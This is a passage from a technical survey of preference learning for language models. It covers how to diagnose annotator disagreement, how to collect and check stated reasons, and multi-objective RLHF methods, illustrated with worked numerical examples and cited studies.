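On the original axes, Ana's and Ben's weights have the same sign for both attributes. In the last column their signs are opposite, and a developer who saw only that column would conclude that they were opposed, even though both would still prefer response C. Any two people whose weights aren't in exactly the same proportions have opposite signs on some axis.

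PCA is especially likely to pick the misleading axis because, when accurate answers tend to be long, responses differ most along the line from long and accurate to short and less accurate. If the two attributes have equal variance, the first component is exactly accuracy minus brevity.

Rotating the axes can't hide strong opposition, because two people whose weights are more than 90° apart have opposite signs on at least one axis of any perpendicular set. Cara's and Dan's weights are 152° apart. Rotation also leaves the angle unchanged, so Ana and Ben are 53° apart on both pairs of axes. Whether some change would help both people doesn't depend on the axes either. But in an embedding with thousands of dimensions, some direction would help almost any two people, and a model may not be able to write a response in that direction. To use the diagnosis, the developer needs axes that correspond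 to possible edits, such as shortening an answer without making it less accurate.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, show that apparent opposition between people can depend on the size of the embedding. They learned an embedding for each of 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, then measured the cosine similarity between each pair of embeddings. With 8 numbers per person, the most negative cosine they list is −0.88, close to exact opposition. With 16 numbers per person, it is −0.38, for a different pair.

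Chance could explain much of the original figure. Among 21 random vectors of 8 numbers, the most negative cosine between any two is typically about −0.8. Splitting the annotators into two groups barely helped predict their votes. The group models were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model.

### Attributes in words

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes preferences in sentences instead of directions. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow written principles, and the inverse method infers such principles from votes. A language model receives each pair with its winning response and generates principles that could explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and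 the method keeps those that agree with the votes more often than not and apply to at least 10% of pairs.

To test whether the principles were informative, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the votes in a set of ordinary human preferences. A GPT-4o judge without principles agreed with 27% of the reversed votes. With principles extracted from 65 other reversed pairs, it agreed with 66%. Following these principles meant favouring qualities the judge would normally penalise.

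A developer could extract one list of principles from Ana's votes and another from Ben's, then look for contradictions between them. The lists would show the direction of each preference but not its weight. If both included "select the more accurate response" and "select the briefer response", they would not explain why Ana and Ben disagree about A and B. The lists could also mislead, because if the more accurate response is longer in most pairs, as it is with A and B, the accuracy principle would mispredict most of Ben's votes, and the method would discard it or even replace it with its opposite.

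Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how often the same list of principles leads to different choices when it is applied in different ways. An AI judge that chose how to weigh the principles and a simple rule that counted each principle as one vote picked the same response only 73% of the time. Different language models applying the same principle to the same pair also agreed 73% of the time, while a model agreed with itself 81% of the time. Removing poor principles and rewriting vague ones raised agreement between the judge and the simple rule to 78%. Two people's lists can therefore appear to conflict because a language model interpreted a principle differently, so the developer should use the same model and the same wording for both.

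In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) try to capture reasons that a single reading of a pair would miss. Language models play several personas and debate each comparison, and the method turns their competing arguments into principles. On two creative-writing benchmarks, it predicted preferences better on average than earlier principle-based methods, and AI annotators preferred its principles. When a vote is split, arguments on both sides are useful hypotheses. But personas can argue for both sides of any pair, even when real annotators found the two responses equally good, so the developer still has to check the arguments against people's votes.

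### Sparse features of preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, combine embeddings with descriptions in words. They train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two responses' embeddings in each pair. This small network rebuilds each difference from a few of 32 features, about four in a typical pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the description if the results don't match the feature.

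Using few features at a time can help with the rotation problem, depending on the data. A pair that differs only in accuracy needs one feature on the original axes but two on the rotated ones, so the autoencoder is more likely to learn the original axes. If every pair trades accuracy for brevity, however, the description with the fewest features is a single one for "accurate but long".

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the vote, controlling for the difference in word count. Averaged over five datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They also matched something in the annotators' written explanations 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features that weren't active in the pair. A feature matched if it concerned the same topic as the explanation, even if the two pointed in opposite directions.

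For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues compared their ten strongest features with ten principles from inverse constitutional AI. Of their 50 features, 43 had a statistically significant effect on votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering with specifics. They did not include the preferences for headings and lists and for unsafe responses on Chatbot Arena.

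### What people disagree about

Some of the clearest conflicts are between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. The voters saw different prompts under different instructions, so the opposite effects don't prove that two people would disagree about the same joke, but a developer who merges the datasets will still train on conflicting votes.

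To estimate individuals' weights, Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment, a dataset with annotator codes. They let each person's weight on a feature vary around an average, following a normal distribution, and estimated the spread. They reported that 18% of annotators prefer prose to lists, unlike the majority. Applying the same method to other features gives the remaining shares in the table.

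| Feature of the response | Average weight | Spread | Share with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts in free prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
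| No discussion of food or cooking | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The format of a response divides these annotators most, which fits the frequent splits over format and verbosity that Zhang and colleagues found by reading pairs. Nearly everyone likes practical suggestions, but some people give them much more weight than others. The last row has the largest share of opposite signs but the least disagreement, because nearly all its weights are so close to zero that the annotators are effectively indifferent. A developer therefore has to look at the size of the weights as well as their signs.

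These shares come from assuming that weights follow a normal curve, not from counting the people on each side. The weights also depend on which responses the dataset contains. Community Alignment and PRISM gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, which differed in whether they would engage with topics such as abortion. Community Alignment prompted one model for answers with diverse values, so its responses differed more in content. Votes can't reveal disagreement about an attribute that never varies between the responses people see, however strong that disagreement may be.

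### Reading the signs

As with rated attributes, the developer compares two people's weights on the same named attribute, but here also checks the range of values consistent with each person's votes. The ranges below are invented examples of 95% intervals.

| One person's weight | The other person's weight | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Difference in weights |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.8 to −0.2 | Opposition |
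| 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.05 to 0.05 | The other person is indifferent to the attribute |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.6 to 0.7 | Too few votes to tell |

With 32 features, chance alone will make some weights look different from zero, so the developer should use a stricter standard than 95% or confirm the result with new votes.

Most people cast too few votes for this comparison. On the scale of the Community Alignment weights, the standard error of one person's weight is roughly 2/√n after n typical votes. After 16 votes it is 0.5, which is larger than the average weight on prose. A weight of −0.37 would be two standard errors from zero only after about 120 votes.

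When a person has cast few votes, personalised models pull their estimate towards the group average. Suppose someone's 16 votes give an estimated weight of 0.30 on prose. Combining this with the group's average of −0.37 and spread of 0.42 gives −0.09. The person now appears to share the majority's dislike of prose, although there is a 39% chance that their true weight is positive. The adjusted estimate is sensible for predicting their next vote, but it is negative only because of other people's votes.

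Leaving length out of a regression can also change the sign of a weight. Suppose a person doesn't care about detail but dislikes long answers, with a weight of −0.6 on length, and suppose detail and length have a correlation of 0.5. A regression without length will give this person a weight of about −0.3 on detail, so they will appear opposed to it when compared with someone who likes detail. Including word count, as Movva and colleagues do, removes this error if the effect of length is linear, but not for people like Hana and Ivan, who each have a preferred length.

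Other missing attributes cause the same problem. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, yet 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user asked for formal outfit ideas and got advice on renting clothes to help the environment. The negative weight probably reflects a nearly universal dislike of irrelevant advice.

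Each person can judge fewer pairs if those pairs differ widely in the feature of interest. For estimating a modest weight, a pair that differs by two standard deviations gives about as much information as four typical pairs. When Movva and colleagues personalised only the weight on prose, choosing pairs with large differences in that feature improved predictions faster than choosing them at random. The gain in accuracy was small, at most 1.1 points with 16 conversations per person, but the personalised model could adapt its formatting to each user without also learning to match their politics.

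## Asking annotators for their reasons

Learning whether one person likes or dislikes lists can take more than a hundred votes, but the person could say so in a sentence. A rationale is an annotator's stated reason for a choice. Unlike the vote alone, it shows which attribute decided the choice and whether the annotator wanted more or less of it.

Ana might explain her vote for A with "it's more accurate", and Ben might explain his vote for B with "it's shorter". These reasons suggest that they weigh accuracy and brevity differently, so a response like C is worth looking for. If Cara writes "it should have helped" and Dan writes "it should have refused", their reasons suggest opposition. Both interpretations assume that annotators know why they chose as they did.

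### Coding the reasons

To compare free-text reasons, a developer first has to code them, which means sorting what people wrote into fixed categories:

1. List every attribute the annotator names, using the same set of attributes for everyone.
2. For each one, record which response the annotator thinks has more of it and whether the annotator wants more or less.
3. Mark concessions, such as "A is more accurate, but…".
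4. Compare the entries of annotators who voted differently.

Concessions are especially useful. If Ben writes "A is more accurate, but B gets to the point", he is counting accuracy in A's favour even though he voted for B. The developer then knows that his weight on accuracy is positive, and can expect him to like C.

| One annotator | The other annotator | What the reasons suggest |
|---|---|---|
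| "A is more accurate" | "B is shorter" | Difference in weights |
| "It should have helped" | "It should have refused" | Opposition |
| "A is more accurate" | "A gets the date wrong" | Disagreement about the facts |
| "The user wanted a command line" | "The user wanted a description" | Different readings of the prompt |
| "The long one is too long" | "The short one is too short" | Different preferred amounts |

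The last row could come from Hana and Ivan. A coder who recorded only "wants less" and "wants more" would wrongly classify them as opposed.

The developer also needs to follow up on reasons about refusal, because "it should have refused" describes an action but not the attribute behind it. Dan may object to the help itself or only to the harm it could do, so the developer can ask him what would have to change for him to accept an answer that helps.

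Annotators also have habits in how they explain their choices. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains models to learn how individual annotators explain their labels. If one annotator nearly always writes about accuracy and another about length, their reasons will differ even on pairs where they care about the same thing. It helps to compare each reason with what that person usually writes.

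### What annotators leave out

If Ben's only stated reason is "it's shorter", a developer might conclude that he doesn't care about accuracy. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* suggests this kind of inference for a mushroom-foraging task in which the options vary in colour, shape and weight. If a user says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape, weight might not matter to them. That is a reasonable guess when the user has named two of the three features. But chatbot responses differ in far more ways, and many annotators will write down only the reason that decided their choice.

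Suppose Petra and Ravi also vote for B. Petra is indifferent to accuracy, and Ravi prefers less accurate answers. The table shows how much of B's lead over A comes from accuracy and how much comes from brevity.

| Voter | Weights (accuracy, brevity) | Lead from accuracy | Lead from brevity | Total lead | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | (0.3, 0.7) | −0.12 | 0.35 | 0.23 | C |
| Petra | (0, 0.46) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | No preference |
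| Ravi | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 | B |

All three prefer B by the same amount, and brevity is the main reason for each of them, so they could each truthfully write "it's shorter". A follow-up question would tell them apart: "If the shorter response had been as accurate as the longer one, would you have liked it more, less or the same?" Ben would answer "more", Petra "the same" and Ravi "less".

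Annotators also tend not to mention what the two responses have in common. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who explained a ranking focused on the differences between the responses, while people who explained a rating mostly wrote about what made each response good. Someone comparing two equally polite answers has no reason to mention politeness, even if they would strongly dislike a rude answer.

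A checklist of possible reasons would reduce these silences, but it could also suggest reasons that annotators didn't have. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions, with or without arguments written by a language model. On one of the two question sets, arguments against the answer lowered the average rating in 69% of cases and raised it in 2%. It is safer to ask an open question first and then ask about particular attributes in neutral words.

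### Collecting reasons from people

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had annotators explain every choice in a free-text box. They believe it was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people. The annotators got little guidance on what to write, and a typical reason is four sentences long, or about 100 words.

The researchers kept only the reasons in which annotators said one response was better, and dropped the other 7.6%. In some of the dropped reasons, annotators listed each response's strengths and weaknesses without comparing the two. In others, they called the responses equal, although the form had no option for a tie. Annotators who were torn or indifferent probably wrote many of the dropped reasons, so a developer studying split votes would want to include those reasons.

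That left 24,698 reasons, with at most three per pair even where five people had judged it. Wang and colleagues also made a smaller set of 6,618, with one reason per pair from an annotator whose score matched the final label. The smaller set is convenient for training, but it leaves out the reasons of annotators who disagreed with the final label.

A language model then checked which attributes the reasons in the smaller set discussed. It found helpfulness in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. The figure for verbosity suggests that length mattered to many annotators, even though verbosity had a near-zero correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2. It doesn't show whether they agreed on whether longer or shorter was better, because the model recorded only whether a reason discussed length and so counted "too wordy" and "more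 detailed" the same.

Community Alignment is better suited to comparing the two sides of a split. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how 3,603 people in five countries chose their favourite of four responses, producing 233,319 comparisons. Annotators explained their choices for 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations. A developer can therefore read reasons from both sides of a disagreement and look up what each person chose in other conversations.

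Movva and colleagues matched explanations to features only by topic. Also coding each explanation as for or against the feature would show whether a person who complains about lists also tends to vote against them.

### Training on reasons

Wang and colleagues tested whether writing out reasons improves a reward model. They trained one version of a language model to write a comparison of two responses and then name the better one, and another to name the better one without explaining. They compared both with reward models that give each response a score. The table shows results on RewardBench, where "Chat-Hard" pairs a good answer with a very good one and "Reasoning" covers maths and code.

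| What the model learned from | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and choices | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Choices only, same format | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Votes with strengths, Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then votes with strengths | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

Reasons don't account for part of the gap between the first row and the last, because the second model also had no reasons and still trailed the scoring models. The model with reasons did slightly better than the second model on the difficult chat pairs, which most resemble the training data, and worse on maths and code. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure. RewardBench measures agreement with a single correct label, so it can't show whether reasons help explain why people disagree.

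Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, got better results with reasons that language models had written. Their method adds a term to direct preference optimization (DPO):

loss = DPO loss − γ × log P(reason | prompt, both responses, which one won)

The language model learns to favour the winning response and to explain why it won, and γ sets how much the explanation counts. On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model roughly 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, while 3,000 pairs were enough when training included reasons.

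The researchers ran two further tests to see whether the content of the reasons mattered. In the first, they shuffled the reasons so that each pair got one written for another pair. The resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the original reasons. In the second, they rewrote the reasons to mean the opposite, and the resulting model won 10% and lost 87%. Relevant, correct reasons worked better than bad ones, so the benefit doesn't come merely from training on more text. They didn't compare bad reasons with no reasons in either test.

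These reasons can't explain a split vote, because the model that wrote them was told which response had won. It would argue for A given Ana's vote and for B given Ben's, whatever their actual reasons. It could also attribute Ana's vote to thoroughness when she wanted accuracy, and training would then push towards longer answers. Just and colleagues noticed that their trained models gave much shorter responses when the reasons mentioned conciseness.

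Some recent work still uses language models to write the reasons. *PALMs* (2026) generates reasons based on personality, moral foundations and other psychological theories, and had two people each rate 600 of them on how well they used the theory and fitted a description of the person. These ratings measure plausibility, and a plausible reason may not be the one the person had.

### Reasons for choices people didn't make

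People may not know their own reasons. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. They explained their choices by differences that didn't exist. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second response more often than the first. If its position was part of the cause, they are unlikely to have mentioned it in their written reasons.

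In a more serious failure, called choice blindness, people defend a choice they didn't make. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and asked them to explain why they had chosen the one they were now shown. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. In a later experiment on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

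In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of those pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

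| Participant's explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9.0% |
| Matched the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the response on the page | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

The second row is more encouraging than the headline figure. Of the 111 specific explanations from people who missed the swap, 62% fitted their real choice, even though these people were looking at the wrong response. They seem to have remembered why they made that choice. Language models first sorted the explanations, which involves some judgement, and Wu checked the results.

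Vague explanations may be a bigger practical problem, because "Good response. I like it" gives no specific reason to code. Wu also found that explanations after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so length and writing time don't help identify the invented ones.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but not how often they are wrong about their reasons for real choices. Participants could see only one response while they wrote. A developer can make it harder for annotators to invent reasons by keeping both responses on the screen, or by asking them to state their criteria before they choose, as Wu suggests.

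### Checking a reason against other choices

A stated reason also predicts how an annotator will vote on other pairs. If Ana voted for A because it was more accurate, she should usually prefer the more accurate response elsewhere. The developer can test this without assuming that she has special insight into her own mind.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) used this approach to answer Nisbett and Wilson in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, which varied on nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers estimated each attribute's weight from the choices and compared these weights with the reports. For the average participant, the correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists who heard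 about the home studies had predicted 0.44.

About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants. Participants also described their weights more accurately than observers who saw all their choices and were paid for accuracy. This suggests that people knew something about their decisions that an outsider couldn't work out from the choices.

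Chatbot annotators may do less well. Participants in these studies knew they should pay attention to how they chose, and the researchers had already listed the attributes. An annotator has to find the relevant differences in several hundred words of text. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that earlier studies in other settings typically found correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 between weights measured in different ways. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no questionnaire about self-insight predicted who would do well, so each annotator needs a separate check.

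A few well-chosen pairs can be enough to check a stated reason when preferences are strong. With weights ten times their original size, Ana picks the more accurate of two equally brief responses 96% of the time when their accuracy differs by 0.4. She would pick the more accurate response in all of five such pairs 82% of the time, compared with 3% for someone choosing at random. The responses in each pair need to be equally brief, because otherwise someone who says "accuracy" but actually chooses by length could pass.

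Ana's reason should also predict her choices better than the average annotator's weights do. Nearly everyone prefers accurate answers, so a reason that predicts no better than those weights is not evidence of anything particular to her.

Later choices are imperfect evidence because explaining a choice can change what a person wants. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices among faces followed the swapped choice, and others in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. An annotator who invents a reason could likewise start choosing by it. Checking the reason against preference votes the annotator cast before giving it avoids this problem. A new pair that varies only the named attribute gives a more direct test.

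### Personal taste or the instructions

An annotator's honest reason can have nothing to do with personal taste. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators may have: extending the designers' judgments to new cases, providing evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. A person may judge the same pair differently in each role.

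The *HelpSteer2-Preference* guidelines fit the first role. They rank following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and favour the shorter response if everything else is equal. As under the PKU-SafeRLHF instructions, Ben has to favour A whatever his own taste. If he votes for B "because it's shorter", he has misapplied the guidelines.

The same guidelines allow "slightly better" for differences that are a matter of personal preference, so two annotators who slightly prefer different responses may have different tastes. The guidelines reserve "much better" for serious differences, such as an error. If two annotators each rate a different response "much better", they have more likely interpreted the facts or the rules differently.

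Vague instructions leave annotators to choose their own role. Coyne gives the example of an early RLHF project in which OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Annotators can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, their own sense of those words or the community's. Coyne calls the resulting mixture of judgments fragmentation and suggests it may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

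Low agreement among annotators is a warning sign when they are supposed to apply a shared standard, but it is expected when they represent a population with varied views.

Suppose Sana and Theo compare two responses to a question about picking locks, one that answers it and one that refuses. Both like the answer better themselves, but believe the company would want the refusal. Sana votes for the response she prefers and writes "it should have helped", while Theo votes as he thinks the company would and writes "it should have refused". Their reasons match Cara's and Dan's word for word, and a coder would record them as opposed even though they agree on which response they like and which one the company would want.

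The developer can find out why two annotators disagree by asking each of them two questions: "Which response would you rather get?" and "Which response best fits the guidelines?" Sana and Theo would answer both questions the same way, so a clearer instruction would end their disagreement. Cara and Dan would still answer the first question differently.

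## Training a model on several rewards at once

Ordinary RLHF trains a language model to raise one number. Multi-objective RLHF keeps several rewards separate instead of merging them into one before training. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) states the goal as a list of K averages, one for each reward:

J_k = average of reward k − β × (distance from the starting model), for k = 1, …, K.

A change that raises one average may lower another, so every method needs a rule for trading them off.

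Each reward can represent an attribute, such as helpfulness, and weights on the attributes represent a user's preferences. These methods usually require non-negative weights that add up to 1, which assumes that people agree which direction of each attribute is better, as Ana and Ben do. Dan's weight on compliance is −0.8, so a method with this requirement can at best treat him as indifferent to compliance.

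Alternatively, each reward can represent everything that one group of annotators wants, with weights of any sign. This assumes that members of a group want similar things and that the developer can tell who belongs to which group. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) assume that the groups are known and that people answer honestly. Chidambaram and colleagues infer the groups from votes.

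### What a weighted sum can miss

The oldest approach multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and trains on the total. Suppose a model can write A at (0.9, 0.3), B at (0.5, 0.8) or a third response, D, at (0.68, 0.53). Neither A nor B is better than D on both accuracy and brevity. With a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on brevity, the totals are

A: 0.30 + 0.60w

B: 0.80 − 0.30w

D: 0.53 + 0.15w

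D beats A only if w is below 0.51 and beats B only if w is above 0.60, so no weights select D. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. A weighted sum can find only points on the outer, convex part of the frontier, and D lies below the straight line from A to B.

Other rules do select D. One maximises the worse-off annotator's score. D gives Ana 0.65 and Ben 0.575, while the lower score is 0.48 under A and 0.56 under B. The Chebyshev rule compares each response with the best available score on each attribute and picks the response whose largest shortfall is smallest. A falls 0.5 short on brevity and B falls 0.4 short on accuracy, while D falls at most 0.27 short on either. A developer could also maximise accuracy among responses with a brevity of at least 0.5. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence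 for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies this kind of training, with one main reward and the others as constraints.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the rules in small simulated environments. When the frontier curved inward, the weighted sum found only the extreme solutions. The Chebyshev rule found several more, but not all of them. The Chebyshev rule is harder to use in large models. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) report in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that such rules often make deep reinforcement learning unstable. Their robotics method uses a smoother version of the rule whenever the objectives conflict.

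D is only a compromise, however. Response C, at (0.9, 0.8), gives Ana 0.88 and Ben 0.83, and every weighted sum with positive weights ranks it above A, B and D, so training on such a sum favors C if the model can write it. The weakness matters once the model can no longer make improvements like C.

Even then, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it wrote A half the time and B half the time, Ana's reward would average 0.67 and Ben's 0.595, both higher than with D. Because RLHF maximises averages, D would be unnecessary if the model could mix responses freely. But every response would be the one that either Ana or Ben likes less, so a developer who wants consistent behaviour may still prefer D. Lu and colleagues also argue that average rewards depend on a model's parameters so irregularly that fixed weights can miss good trade-offs in practice.

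### One model for many weights

If Ana and Ben want different balances of the rewards, a weighted sum needs a separate training run for each person. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes a series of attempts to avoid these separate runs.

Rewarded soups, from 2023, trains one expert model per reward and then averages the experts' parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

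To weight the rewards equally, the developer uses the midpoint between the experts' parameters. The experts must share an architecture and a starting point, and the method assumes that parameters on the line between them produce sensible trade-offs. Nobody trains the merged model, so training doesn't test this assumption. Bone Soups (2025) trains each expert on a skewed mixture of rewards, such as 70% and 30%, and adjusts the averaging to account for those mixtures.

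Multi-objective DPO, also from 2023, adapts direct preference optimization to a fixed set of weights. In DPO, a response's implied reward is β times the log of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model. The multi-objective version sets this equal to the weighted sum wr₁ + (1 − w)r₂. Given votes on the first attribute and an existing reward model for the second, it solves for the missing reward:

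gap in r₁ = [gap in implied reward − (1 − w) × gap in r₂] / w.

Training then fits this gap to the votes with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the weights are equal and one response wins on harmlessness but trails by 2 on helpfulness. If the language model's implied rewards for the two responses are equal, the formula gives a harmlessness lead of 2, which already fits the vote well. Ordinary DPO would push the model much harder towards the harmless response. Chidambaram and colleagues object that such methods often need separate ratings for each attribute, and that the developer has to choose the attributes before collecting data.

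Other methods give the weights to the model as an input. SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) put target reward scores in the prompt and fine-tune on examples with those scores, so the developer has to know each reward's range. Panacea (2024) builds the weights into the model's parameters. MO-ODPO (2025) puts the weights in the prompt and trains on pairs of responses that the model generates during training.

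Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO is among the strongest recent results. Its prompts begin with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reinforcement learning rewards the model according to those weights. Earlier methods drew the training weights from a fixed distribution, whereas MAESTRO keeps shifting the distribution towards the weights on which the model currently does worst. This matters because which weights are difficult depends on the rewards being combined. Of three fixed distributions, the one concentrated on balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

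The table gives the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | How a user's weights enter | Models | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A separate training run for each set | 11 | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | Average of the experts' parameters | 2 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | Corrected average of the experts' parameters | 2 | At least 18.78 |
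| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | 1 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | Settings inside the model | 1 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | Percentages in the prompt | 1 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO also had the largest hypervolume on all three pairs of rewards that Lee and colleagues measured this way. Hypervolume is the size of the region of reward scores that a set of results equals or beats. A and B together cover an area of 0.52, measured from zero. Adding D raises the area to 0.56, and adding C raises it to 0.72.

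In one example, a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. The model listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights, it listed animals and told the user to check local laws and get a licence. Cara would probably like the last answer. Dan might too if he worries about illegal hunting, but not if he objects to hunting itself.

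On summaries of Reddit posts, the rewards for capturing the main point and for staying faithful to the post hardly conflicted. Many sets of weights produced results that were worse on both rewards than those of another set. A developer should therefore check that two rewards conflict before letting users choose the balance between them.

### Updates that raise every reward

When some change to a model would raise every reward, a developer can train toward it without choosing how to weight the rewards. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) calculates each reward's gradient, the direction in the model's parameters that raises that reward fastest. It then moves the parameters along the shortest weighted average of those gradients, and stops if that average is zero. The same rule finds a shared direction for annotators.

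The rewards are averages over many prompts, so a step that raises all of them can still make particular answers worse. The developer also has little control over where the algorithm stops. According to *SURF* (2026), such methods typically return one solution per run, which may not match the balance the developer wants between the rewards. With Cara's and Dan's utilities as the two rewards, the algorithm would improve clarity, but the model's compliance, which they disagree about, would depend on how the starting model already behaved.

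*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that methods of this kind often need a lot of computation and that researchers have mostly applied them to simple settings. PAMA (2025) applied the idea to language models, and Lu and colleagues compared it with fixed weights on maths problems, rewarding accuracy, conciseness and clear steps. The model trained with PAMA solved 36.0% of the problems using about 1,936 tokens each, while the model trained with equal fixed weights solved 83.2% using 687. Lu and colleagues rebuilt PAMA from its description because its code wasn't public, so their version may perform worse than the original.

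Their own approach changes the weights during training. If the developer has chosen weights, it keeps them but multiplies the total reward by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(gain in hypervolume),

so that training pushes harder after the model reaches a new trade-off. With weights that favoured accuracy, this raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0%, cut the average length from 701 to 619 tokens and slightly improved clarity. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%, while length and clarity improved a little. If the developer has no weights in mind, a second version shifts weight towards the rewards whose gradients contribute most to overall improvement. On the same problems, it found better trade-offs than three sets of fixed weights.

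### When the reward contradicts everyone

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a single pooled reward, trained in the standard way, can give the lower of two scores to the response that every annotator prefers. This violates a requirement they call Pareto optimality.

The failure can affect people who differ only in their weights. Suppose two-thirds of annotators have Ana's weights and one-third have Ben's, and everyone always votes for the response with the higher utility.

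| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.425 |
| X | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.780 | 0.730 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.502 | 0.757 |

Z is as accurate as Y and very slightly briefer, so everyone prefers Z to Y. If the annotators vote on all six pairs, the linear Bradley-Terry reward that best fits their votes has a weight of about 1.20 on accuracy and −0.29 on brevity, even though nobody dislikes brevity. This reward therefore scores Y above Z.

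The negative weight comes mainly from the comparison between W and X. Ana prefers W by only 0.02, but her vote doesn't record how small the difference is. The reward model has to give W a clear lead, and W is only 0.15 more accurate than X, so part of the lead comes from rewarding W's length. The unanimous vote for Z does little to correct this because Y and Z are almost identical.

Ge and colleagues' result has these conditions:

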